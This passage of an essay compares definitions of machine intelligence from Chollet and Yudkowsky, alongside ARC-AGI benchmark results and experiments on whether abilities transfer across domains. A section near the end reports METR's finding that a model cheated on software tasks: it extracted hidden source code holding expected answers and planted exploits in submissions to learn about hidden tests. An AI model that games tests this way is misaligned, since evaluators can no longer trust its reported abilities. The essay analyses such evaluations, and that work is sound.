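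*Experience*, $E$, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, also as a share of $H(S)$:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t) \right],$$

where $M_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives then. Suppose one system learns all it needs in ten steps of a course and another needs a hundred. Chollet counts only ten steps against the fast learner, even if it sits through the other ninety, but all hundred against the slow one.

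He then defines intelligence over a scope as

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G}{P + E} \right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the skill required on task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on reaching it. The sum includes only the *curricula* $C$ (courses of training) that bring the system to that skill, and $p_C$ is the probability of each.

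To see how the formula works, set the skill, the value and the curriculum's probability to 1. If a task has a difficulty of 0.6, and the system has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.3, its score is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.2 + 0.3} = 1.2.$$

A second system that has the same priors but needs only 0.1 of experience scores $0.6/0.3 = 2.0$. A third system starts with the complete solution and does not need to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty is zero and it scores zero, however well it performs.

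### The goal is an assumption

Chollet assumes that the system's goal is to write highly skilled programs, and says that he does "not attempt to model why" it should have this goal. That is reasonable in a measure of learning, just as a teacher can record how fast students learn without asking why they study. But because Chollet assumes the goal, his definition is not evidence that an intelligent system must have one. The goal he assumes also concerns learning the task rather than anything in the world.

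Chollet's definition also separates the intelligent system from the skill program it produces, which is what acts. He calls the skill program a "non-intelligent output artifact", and says that people confuse the two because in humans they go together. When researchers write a chess program, the intelligence is theirs. Similarly, a company's training algorithm could be highly intelligent by his measure without the network it produces being intelligent, let alone having a goal. Someone who argues "advanced AI is highly intelligent, so it will pursue something" would need to explain how the intelligence of the training process leads to a goal in the network.

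This separation is less sharp in systems that keep learning while people use them. A language model can take notes on an unfamiliar game and use them to play better, although its weights never change. In Chollet's terms, the model and its notes are then an intelligent system, and its current method of playing is a skill program. He introduces the evaluation phase only to measure skill at one moment, and says that in real tests the whole system continues to adapt. The same machine then both learns and acts, but the formula still measures only how efficiently it learns.

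### Why the shortest rule can fail

Chollet also denies that generalising is the same as finding the shortest description of past behaviour. Suppose a system has seen two points on a line, $-0.75$ labelled false and $0.15$ labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if $x > 0$". The next point is $-0.1$, and its label is true, so the rule fails. A longer nearest-neighbour program, which stores the old points and copies the label of the closest one, succeeds because $-0.1$ is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one.

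Chollet explains that the shortest program for past situations discards all information that those situations didn't require, even if later ones may. He concludes that a system that always writes the simplest program that fits its data can do well only on tasks with zero generalisation difficulty. This conflicts with the claim that intelligence is compression, at least if compression means keeping only the shortest rule that fits.

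The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that longer rules usually do better. With only two stored points, the nearest-neighbour program is equivalent to "true if $x > -0.3$", and those points give no reason to prefer a boundary at $-0.3$ to one at 0. If the third label had been false, the shorter rule would have been right. Even so, the example is enough to show that we can't infer a preference for short rules from high intelligence in Chollet's sense.

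### The robot after its first correction

The warehouse robot could get a perfect score in training by following either colour or address. Suppose the shortest perfect program for training follows colour, and the company then evaluates the robot on blue parcels and scores it by address. The generalisation difficulty is the share of the address-following program that someone who already had the colour-following program would still have to write. It might be a tenth, since both programs contain the same routines for driving and lifting. The difficulty depends on what the company wants, because it would be zero if the company scored the same robot, after the same training, by colour.

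Now the company resumes training with blue parcels and corrects the robot's mistakes. If two robots have the same priors, the one that learns the address rule from a few corrections scores higher on Chollet's measure than the one that needs thousands. This efficiency helps the company while it keeps making corrections, because the robot soon stops leaving blue parcels on the belt.

We can't tell from the score which rule the robot followed before the first correction. If two tasks have identical training but one is scored by address and the other by colour, the robot will be right on one and wrong on the other whichever rule it has picked up, so a high average over both doesn't identify the rule. A scope of human tasks would slightly favour the address rule, because people care more about addresses than about the colour of boxes. But a high average is still as weak a guide to the robot's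 behaviour in one particular warehouse as it is in Legg and Hutter's measure.

### From grid puzzles to games

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one can't be calculated exactly, so Chollet designed a test based loosely on it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must apply that rule to a new grid. Giving so few examples limits the test-taker's experience, and since every puzzle has a different rule, memorising old answers shouldn't help.

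To limit the role of prior knowledge, Chollet based the puzzles only on knowledge that some developmental psychologists believe humans are born with. This includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that agents pursue goals, as well as a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. In the foundation's 2024 competition, systems that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test reached 53.5%. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a higher score, 55.5%, for the team MindsAI. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that write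 out long chains of reasoning before answering, also made rapid progress.

The foundation responded in March 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve each puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models at first scored zero and reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes how the strongest entries repeatedly proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and revised it.

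Scores on both puzzle tests are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

It is uncertain how much of this progress is efficient learning, as *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The real test then contains little that is new to the model. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When tested on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is the standard colour code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. By Chollet's formula, such training raises a system's priors and lowers the difficulty of the puzzles, so a system's ARC score could rise while its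 intelligence score falls.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or point at a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls this last part "goal-setting" and says that agents must decide what to aim at using cues from the game and their "own intrinsic drive". "Goal acquisition", the term in the foundation's earlier report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), is more accurate, because the game sets the winning condition and the prompt that every model receives in the official test begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A model gets no credit for pursuing a different aim, such as making patterns on the grid. A high score therefore shows that a model,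 when told to win, can work out an aim that somebody else has set and pursue it competently in an unfamiliar environment. It doesn't show what the model would pursue without that instruction.

Unlike the puzzle tests, the games measure experience directly, by counting actions. If the median successful person completes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for the level is

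$$\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The penalty for extra actions is squared, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. The designers rejected games in which random play could often succeed, and a model that tries everything gets a low score because of the squared penalty.

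When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set records of 62.7% in one official set-up and 99.9% in another. The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, returns the model's moves to the game and controls the model's memory.

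OpenAI had complained about the harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that using one standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

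The foundation now reports both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
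|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but effort explains little of the gap, because scores with the adapter are at least 96.7% at every setting. The gap depends much more on what information the model can retain.

Chollet's definition accounts for this. It treats an intelligent system as including its current state and the procedure that updates that state, and a harness changes both. The same network in two harnesses is therefore two intelligent systems, and their scores can differ. Which score to use depends on the question. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly uses 62.7% to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official harness. The adapter is better for finding out what Astra can learn with the memory its developer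 designed for it. It is also closer to the conditions for human players, who remember their thinking from one move to the next.

ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness as a test of general intelligence, because it thinks a future general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* had said that machines capable of highly efficient, paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Astra hasn't shown that kind of innovation, but it is now hard to argue that AI systems need far more practice than people to learn a small, unfamiliar game.

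### What the action count leaves out

Astra's result does not show that it is more intelligent than a person by Chollet's formula, because nobody has measured its priors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game has a difficulty of 0.6 for both of them. A person with priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2 scores 1.5. A model that needs half as much experience, 0.1, but starts with priors of 0.5 scores only 1.0. The person would rank first by the formula, even though the model would rank first by action count.

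In 2019 Chollet thought it generally impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. He also wrote that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it. A strict reading of this rule excludes every large language model, since each has learned from far more text than anyone could read. A defender can answer that the formula counts only relevant knowledge, and that knowing French or organic chemistry does not help in a game with no words and unfamiliar rules. The designers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games. This answer is fair, but it depends on how much a model has practised on similar games, which developers rarely disclose.

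Critics raised this possibility about Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic had not explained the model's jump, and targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes. The foundation protects against this mainly by scoring models on private games that are deliberately different from the public ones. An early experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* suggests this helps. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The private games offer less protection against a developer who trains a model on a huge variety of invented games.

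The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48%, so a model can do better than a typical person without reaching 100%. Astra did better than a typical person even on the Standard harness if the public and private games are comparable, but they probably aren't quite, because the private ones are harder.

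Others doubt how much a set of games can show about general intelligence. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, researchers warn that Astra's record depended on heavy optimisation of the set-up. ARC Prize itself says it is not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world situations.

One difficulty with the definition is that $G$, $P$ and $E$ are ratios of program lengths, so they depend on the reference machine. The effect may be considerable for a grid puzzle whose rule takes only a few hundred bits. The weights $\omega_T$ also depend on which tasks the person measuring cares about. Chollet acknowledges this and offers the definition as a guide for research, not as the one true account of intelligence.

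Chollet's definition is also hard to apply to worries about powerful AI, because it doesn't count what a system already knows how to do. A company could spend enough on data to build a system that did most office work superbly but learned new tasks slowly. Chollet would score it low, though it might still be able to do a great deal of harm. He agrees that skill is the right measure when people only want a system to do a task exactly as specified. The office system would be weak when the work changed in ways its developers had not foreseen, and how much that limited it would depend on how quickly they could collect new data and retrain it.

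## Yudkowsky: intelligence as the power to steer outcomes

Yudkowsky starts from the system's own preferences, whereas Legg and Hutter let the environment supply the goal and Chollet assumes one. In two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, he measures a system's power by how highly it ranks the outcomes it brings about. Of the definitions so far, this one comes closest to guaranteeing that an intelligent system has a goal, though the guarantee may be empty.

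### Counting the outcomes

Yudkowsky calls the quantity *optimisation power*. To calculate it, list everything that could have happened and rank the list by the system's *preference ordering*, from worst to best. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in X : y \succeq x\}|}{|X|}.$$

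Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes, $x$ is the outcome achieved, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. The fraction is the chance that a random pick from $X$ would do at least as well as $x$. Each extra bit halves this fraction, so a system with 20 bits of power can achieve an outcome that a random pick would match or beat about one time in a million.

Suppose a machine could finish in any of 1,024 equally likely end states, and it finishes in state 700. If a preference ordering ranks that state first, only one state in 1,024 is at least as good, and the machine has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. If the ordering ranks it 512th, half of all states are at least as good, and the machine has exerted 1 bit. If the ordering ranks it last, the machine has exerted 0 bits. The machine did the same thing in all three cases, so its optimization power is undefined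 without an ordering.

### When success reveals a preference

If intelligence is optimisation power, then in a sense intelligent systems have goals by definition, because optimisation power can only be scored against an ordering of outcomes by preference. But a rock also has such an ordering, since we can rank whatever the rock does first and give it the highest possible score. The economist Robin Hanson made the general point in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) that unless we restrict the possible preferences, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. He added that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

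Yudkowsky defends his definition by arguing that we infer a system's preferences from its repeated successes and then use them to predict what it will achieve. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue can't predict its moves or the final position, but can predict that it will win. We can always give a machine that acts at random a score of 10 bits if we write the preference ordering after seeing the outcome, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits under an ordering we wrote beforehand.

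*Measuring Optimization Power* makes the test more exact by comparing the lengths of descriptions. Suppose the machine runs 20 times and each run ends in one of the top four states in some ordering. A plain record of the results takes 10 bits per run, or 200 bits in total. A reader who knows the ordering needs only 2 bits per run to identify which of the four occurred, or 40 bits in total. If the ordering itself takes 60 bits to describe, the total is 100 bits, half the length of the plain record. For a single run, the description that uses the ordering would be longer, at 62 bits against 10. It becomes shorter than the plain record from the eighth run on.

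The inference works only if the ordering stays the same while we watch. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most things we usefully describe as optimisers have preferences more stable than this requires. The ordering must also be consistent. In evolution, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and no ranking fits that cycle.

There must also be no simpler explanation that leaves goals out. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Describing a system as having a goal becomes useful when we can interfere with it and still predict the result, although we can't predict the steps. For example, we can predict that Deep Blue will beat most people whichever opening they try, without knowing which moves it will make. Yudkowsky notes that this condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could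 predict a human brain as we predict moving parts in a machine, without mentioning goals. His test therefore shows that a goal fits the system's behaviour, but not that the system represents the goal internally.

A reader of the same post pointed out that if we know any optimiser in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was at work. This holds even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. We therefore need some idea of what an optimiser would have done, as well as what chance would have done.

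These conditions give content to the claim that intelligent systems have goals. For strong chess programs, the evidence is overwhelming. But that evidence comes from watching a system succeed repeatedly despite interference, and calling a system that doesn't exist yet "intelligent" can't replace those observations.

### Ten parcels

If the warehouse robot handles ten parcels a day and can either deliver each one to the north door or leave it, the day has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible results. In training, where colour and address always match, a perfect day is the single best result whether we rank results by address or by colour, so the robot exerts 10 bits of optimization under both orderings.

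Now suppose that five of the ten parcels are blue ones for the north door or red ones for other doors, and the robot follows colour. By colour it has another perfect day and another 10 bits. By address it has made five mistakes. Of the 1,024 possible results, 638 contain five mistakes or fewer, so its power is

$$-\log_2 \frac{638}{1{,}024} \approx 0.7 \text{ bits}.$$

A year of perfect training days is excellent evidence that the robot is steering towards something, but both orderings shorten the record of that year by the same amount. Yudkowsky's test can therefore distinguish between the orderings only by the length of their descriptions, which depends on the language used to describe them.

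Comparing description lengths this way could mislead someone who wants to show that goals are simple. An observer who follows Yudkowsky's test will choose the shortest ordering that accounts for the behaviour. If that ordering is simple, that may be because the observer was looking for a short one.

### Compared with what?

The calculations above treat every outcome as equally likely. Yudkowsky allows any measure over outcomes, meaning a weighting by how probable each would be if nothing were optimising. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposals on LessWrong, uses a *default distribution*, the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimisation power is then the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

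The choice of default can greatly change the robot's measured power. If the alternative is to toss a coin for each parcel, the robot's perfect day measures 10 bits. If the alternative is a worker who handles each parcel correctly 99% of the time, the worker would have a perfect day about nine times in ten, and the robot's power drops to about 0.15 bits. If the alternative is to switch the robot off, every parcel stays on the belt and a perfect day has a probability of zero. The robot's power is then infinite, as is the power of a robot that delivers one parcel correctly and ignores the rest.

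One commenter on the review thought that finding the right default was practically the whole problem. The measure requires common knowledge as an input, such as the fact that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. Another commenter worried that someone who knew everything about a machine would never be surprised by it, and so would never count it as an optimiser. The reply was that the default describes what we would expect if no optimiser were present, so knowing the machine's plans makes no difference. That seems right, but we still have to decide what a warehouse without an optimiser looks like.

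### Measures that use more than a ranking

A ranking also omits how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three ought to count for more when second is nearly as good as first. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore explores a measure based on a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. The measure is the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

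Utilities have no natural zero, and the measure depends on where the zero is set. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the best one supplies two thirds of the total, which gives about 0.6 bits. Adding 10 to every utility leaves all the agent's choices unchanged, but the best outcome now supplies 12/33 of the total, which gives about 1.5 bits. The review considers measuring utilities from the worst outcome instead. The choice of zero would then no longer matter, but adding a worse catastrophe to the list would change the result, even if that catastrophe had no chance of happening.

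John Wentworth proposes giving each outcome $x$ a probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$, where $u(x)$ is its utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for those probabilities. The equivalence is exact, but the number of bits doesn't measure the agent's power. A difference of one unit of utility corresponds to a difference of one bit, so doubling every utility doubles the differences in bits without changing what the agent does.

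Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. This definition uses neither a utility function nor a default distribution. We could test the robot by pushing it off course or knocking a parcel out of its grip, then checking whether the parcel still reaches the door.

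This definition makes precise the idea that we can recognize a goal by how a system recovers from interference. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push also fits the definition, so meeting it is, on its own, a weak reason to expect planning. The definition also doesn't resolve the ambiguity about parcels, because both rules pick out the same target set in training, however hard we push the robot.

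### Power, effort and resources

A burglar who tries all 1,024 codes on a lock exerts the same 10 bits as one who works out the code from the owner's birthday. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that if time and computing power were unlimited, the best method would usually be to try everything. Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author, objected that the size of the target is a poor guide to difficulty. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be almost impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. Yudkowsky held that difficulty depends on who is searching, and that he was measuring the result, not the effort.

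To measure intelligence, though, *Optimization* proposes dividing power by the resources used. This is why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but it needed a global ecosystem and vast stretches of time. When a reader complained that cutting off a man's limbs would make him less intelligent, Yudkowsky answered that the man would lose power, but that if he could still shape the world as he wished, he must be very intelligent.

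The same distinction helps answer an objection from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin had a state and an army, and by Yudkowsky's method we should divide what he achieved by those resources.

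But literally dividing optimisation power by resources can rank a weaker system above a stronger one. Suppose one system exerts 20 bits using one unit of resources, and another exerts 40 bits using four. The first scores 20 and the second scores 10, although the second can hit a target of one in a trillion and is the more dangerous system. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that we need only the notion of a powerful optimisation process to discuss whether an AI could harm humanity. Efficiency matters there mainly as a sign of how much power a system would gain from more resources.

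Dividing by resources does not remove the need for a preference ordering either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), argues that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else you want, so what counts as a resource depends on your ultimate goal.

### Across domains

Yudkowsky's fuller definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". The term "cross-domain" excludes a program like Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Anything intelligent by this definition can apply its abilities in new domains, but whether a given AI meets the definition is an open question. The 2008 posts give no formula for how many domains a system must cover or how different they must be. Yudkowsky says that nobody can calculate optimisation power exactly outside small formal problems, and he treats it as an ideal that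 other measures approximate.

The cross-domain part also raises the question of whether goals survive learning. Another reader of *Optimization* objected that the measure needs a fixed list of outcomes, whereas a mind that learns may change its *ontology*, the set of concepts in which it represents the world. A three-year-old has no concept of fine literature, so cannot rank outcomes by it. Yudkowsky replied that new knowledge usually opens new paths to old goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want the same thing as the candle-makers, who knew none of the physics. He allowed one exception, that a mind may need to restate its ultimate values in its new concepts. Anyone who claims that an AI will pursue the same goal outside its training must assume that this restatement preserves the goal.

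### Scoring predictions and scoring steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares divided intelligence into prediction and steering. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why only steering needs a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky has an 80% chance of being blue and a 20% chance of being grey. If the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, an honest forecast averages $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Claiming certainty that it will be blue averages 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast has the best average, and claiming certainty scores negative infinity the first time the sky is grey.

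According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the logarithm is the only scoring rule that rewards honest predictions and gives the same total whether we treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Good predictors tend to agree because they all face the same reality. Developers use this score to train language models to predict text, so the predictive half of the definition fits present systems well, and we can measure predictive skill without knowing a system's goals.

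By contrast, if a pizza arrives with pineapple on it, Bob, who likes pineapple, has steered well, and Alice, who hates it, has steered badly. Yudkowsky and Soares support the separation of prediction from steering with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one of several results about consistent choice. They illustrate it with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has let a failure of steering change his prediction of how the grapes taste, and he loses out if he later refuses to buy them at a low price.

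Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, objects that using one word for both prediction and steering assumes the conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but not clear it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction sometimes requires experiments. The review answers that systems that can't act will just get some predictions wrong. A weather model that can run experiments may forecast better than one that can't, but it still doesn't control the weather.

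The review is right that good prediction does not imply wide control. It is less convincing in claiming that language models cannot act in the world and that conventional, hand-built software sets an AI agent's goals and makes its plans. Developers now use language models for software tasks that take people hours, and the models themselves make many of the decisions, including some that nobody asked them to make.

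### A model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

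| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, METR thought that Sol was not significantly beyond the best models of the time. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

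METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of human work, while optimisation power is measured by counting possible outcomes, but both depend on how we rank outcomes. Sol's estimated ability, based on the same recorded runs, rises more than twentyfold if we rank "the tests pass" at the top instead of "the model solves the task within the rules".

We might try to infer Sol's own ordering from the same runs. The tasks it solved honestly don't help us choose between the two orderings, because they count as successes under both. The tasks on which it cheated fit "make the tests pass" better. But METR believes that the prompts in the test set-up and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. If a different prompt would have made Sol follow the rules, its ordering depends on the prompt, and a fixed preference for passing tests describes it poorly.

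## Whether ability in one domain carries over to others

Premise 2 is that a highly intelligent system's abilities carry over to domains outside its training. Evidence for it usually supports one of three easily confused claims. *Correlation* means that systems good at one domain tend to be good at others. *Transfer* means that training in one domain improves performance in another. A *common mechanism* means that the same internal machinery produces a system's ability in both domains.

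Suppose three companies have training budgets of 1, 2 and 4 units. Each spends half on chess and half on law, and its model's score in each subject equals the amount spent on that subject. The models score 0.5, 1 and 2 in both chess and law, so the scores are perfectly correlated even though ability in one subject doesn't transfer to the other. If the middle company spends another unit on chess, its model's chess score rises to 2 and its law score stays at 1.

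Transfer can also occur even when the correlation is negative. Suppose all three companies have a budget of 4 and spend 3, 2 and 1 on chess and the rest on law. Suppose also that a quarter of the spending on each subject counts towards the other. The chess scores are then 3.25, 2.5 and 1.75, and the law scores are 1.75, 2.5 and 3.25. The best model at chess is the worst at law, even though its chess training helped it with law.

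Training in one subject can improve a model's scores in another without a common mechanism for reasoning. If examiners in chess and law both deduct marks for answers that aren't in a particular format, a model that learns the format from chess problems will also gain marks in law.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics object to general ability on mathematical grounds. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no feasible system could be good at every computable task.

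David Wolpert and William Macready proved this theorem for search problems in 1997. Let $X$ be a finite set of places to look and $Y$ a finite set of values that a place might have. A problem is a function $f$ from $X$ to $Y$. A search algorithm looks at one place after another, never the same one twice, and can use the values it has found to choose where to look next. Let $d_m^y$ be a list of values found in the first $m$ looks. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, any $m$ and any such list,

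$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum counts every possible function once. If performance depends only on the values found, all algorithms therefore have the same average performance over all problems.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to find a parcel in a row of three shelves, each either full or empty, and may look at two of them. Every search method does equally well across the eight possible layouts, finding a parcel in six, whether or not the first result affects the second choice. But if the staff always fill the shelves from the right, only four layouts can occur. A robot that starts at the right-hand end then finds a parcel on its first look in three of the four, while one that starts at the left-hand end does so in only one.

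The theorem holds because it weights every layout equally. A row of 1,000 shelves has $2^{1000}$ layouts, and almost none of them can be described much more briefly than by listing every shelf. So the average is almost entirely over layouts with no pattern, where the shelves already seen give no information about the rest. Our world has many patterns, and some, such as the laws of physics, hold in every warehouse.

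Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with limited energy does better by spending it on a few tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many, since each task's share would shrink towards zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share, and therefore that ability in one task does not carry over to others. If learning one task also helps with others, the same energy serves several tasks.

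The theorem shows that a learner can beat blind search only on problems that suit its assumptions. An ability can carry over from mathematics to law only if some of the assumptions that work in mathematics also work in law, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train a language model in one domain and test it in others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and they rewarded correct final answers. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts. The table gives selected scores, in per cent, before and after training.

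| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

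Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14, though some of the changes were under a point. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its CodeContests score rose to 30.2 and its AIME score to 46.2, but its scores for tool use and following instructions fell further. Training on mathematics evidently transfers to some tasks, but which ones depends on the model as well as the training.

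Some of these changes probably aren't changes in ability. Qwen's score on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, rose from 11.8 to 53.6 after it practised mathematics, but Qwen could probably already read. CoQA scores an answer by how closely its words match a reference answer, so a model can gain a lot by learning to answer briefly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a clearer case. A model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 65% after training on other material, but the first score was so low largely because the model didn't put its answers in the required form. Imitating examples taught it the form and raised its score to 55%, and reinforcement learning added the last ten points.

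Answer format can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge. Cheng and colleagues trained other copies of both models to imitate a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen's AIME score reached 63.0, but both copies scored zero on a science benchmark where the originals had scored 42.2 and 36.7. Scores of exactly zero suggest that the copies failed to give answers in a form that could be graded, rather than that they had lost all their scientific knowledge.

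To explain the mixed results of reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's strategies on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The trained model averaged 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, every earlier attempt compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where the answer could be. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have used binary search here.

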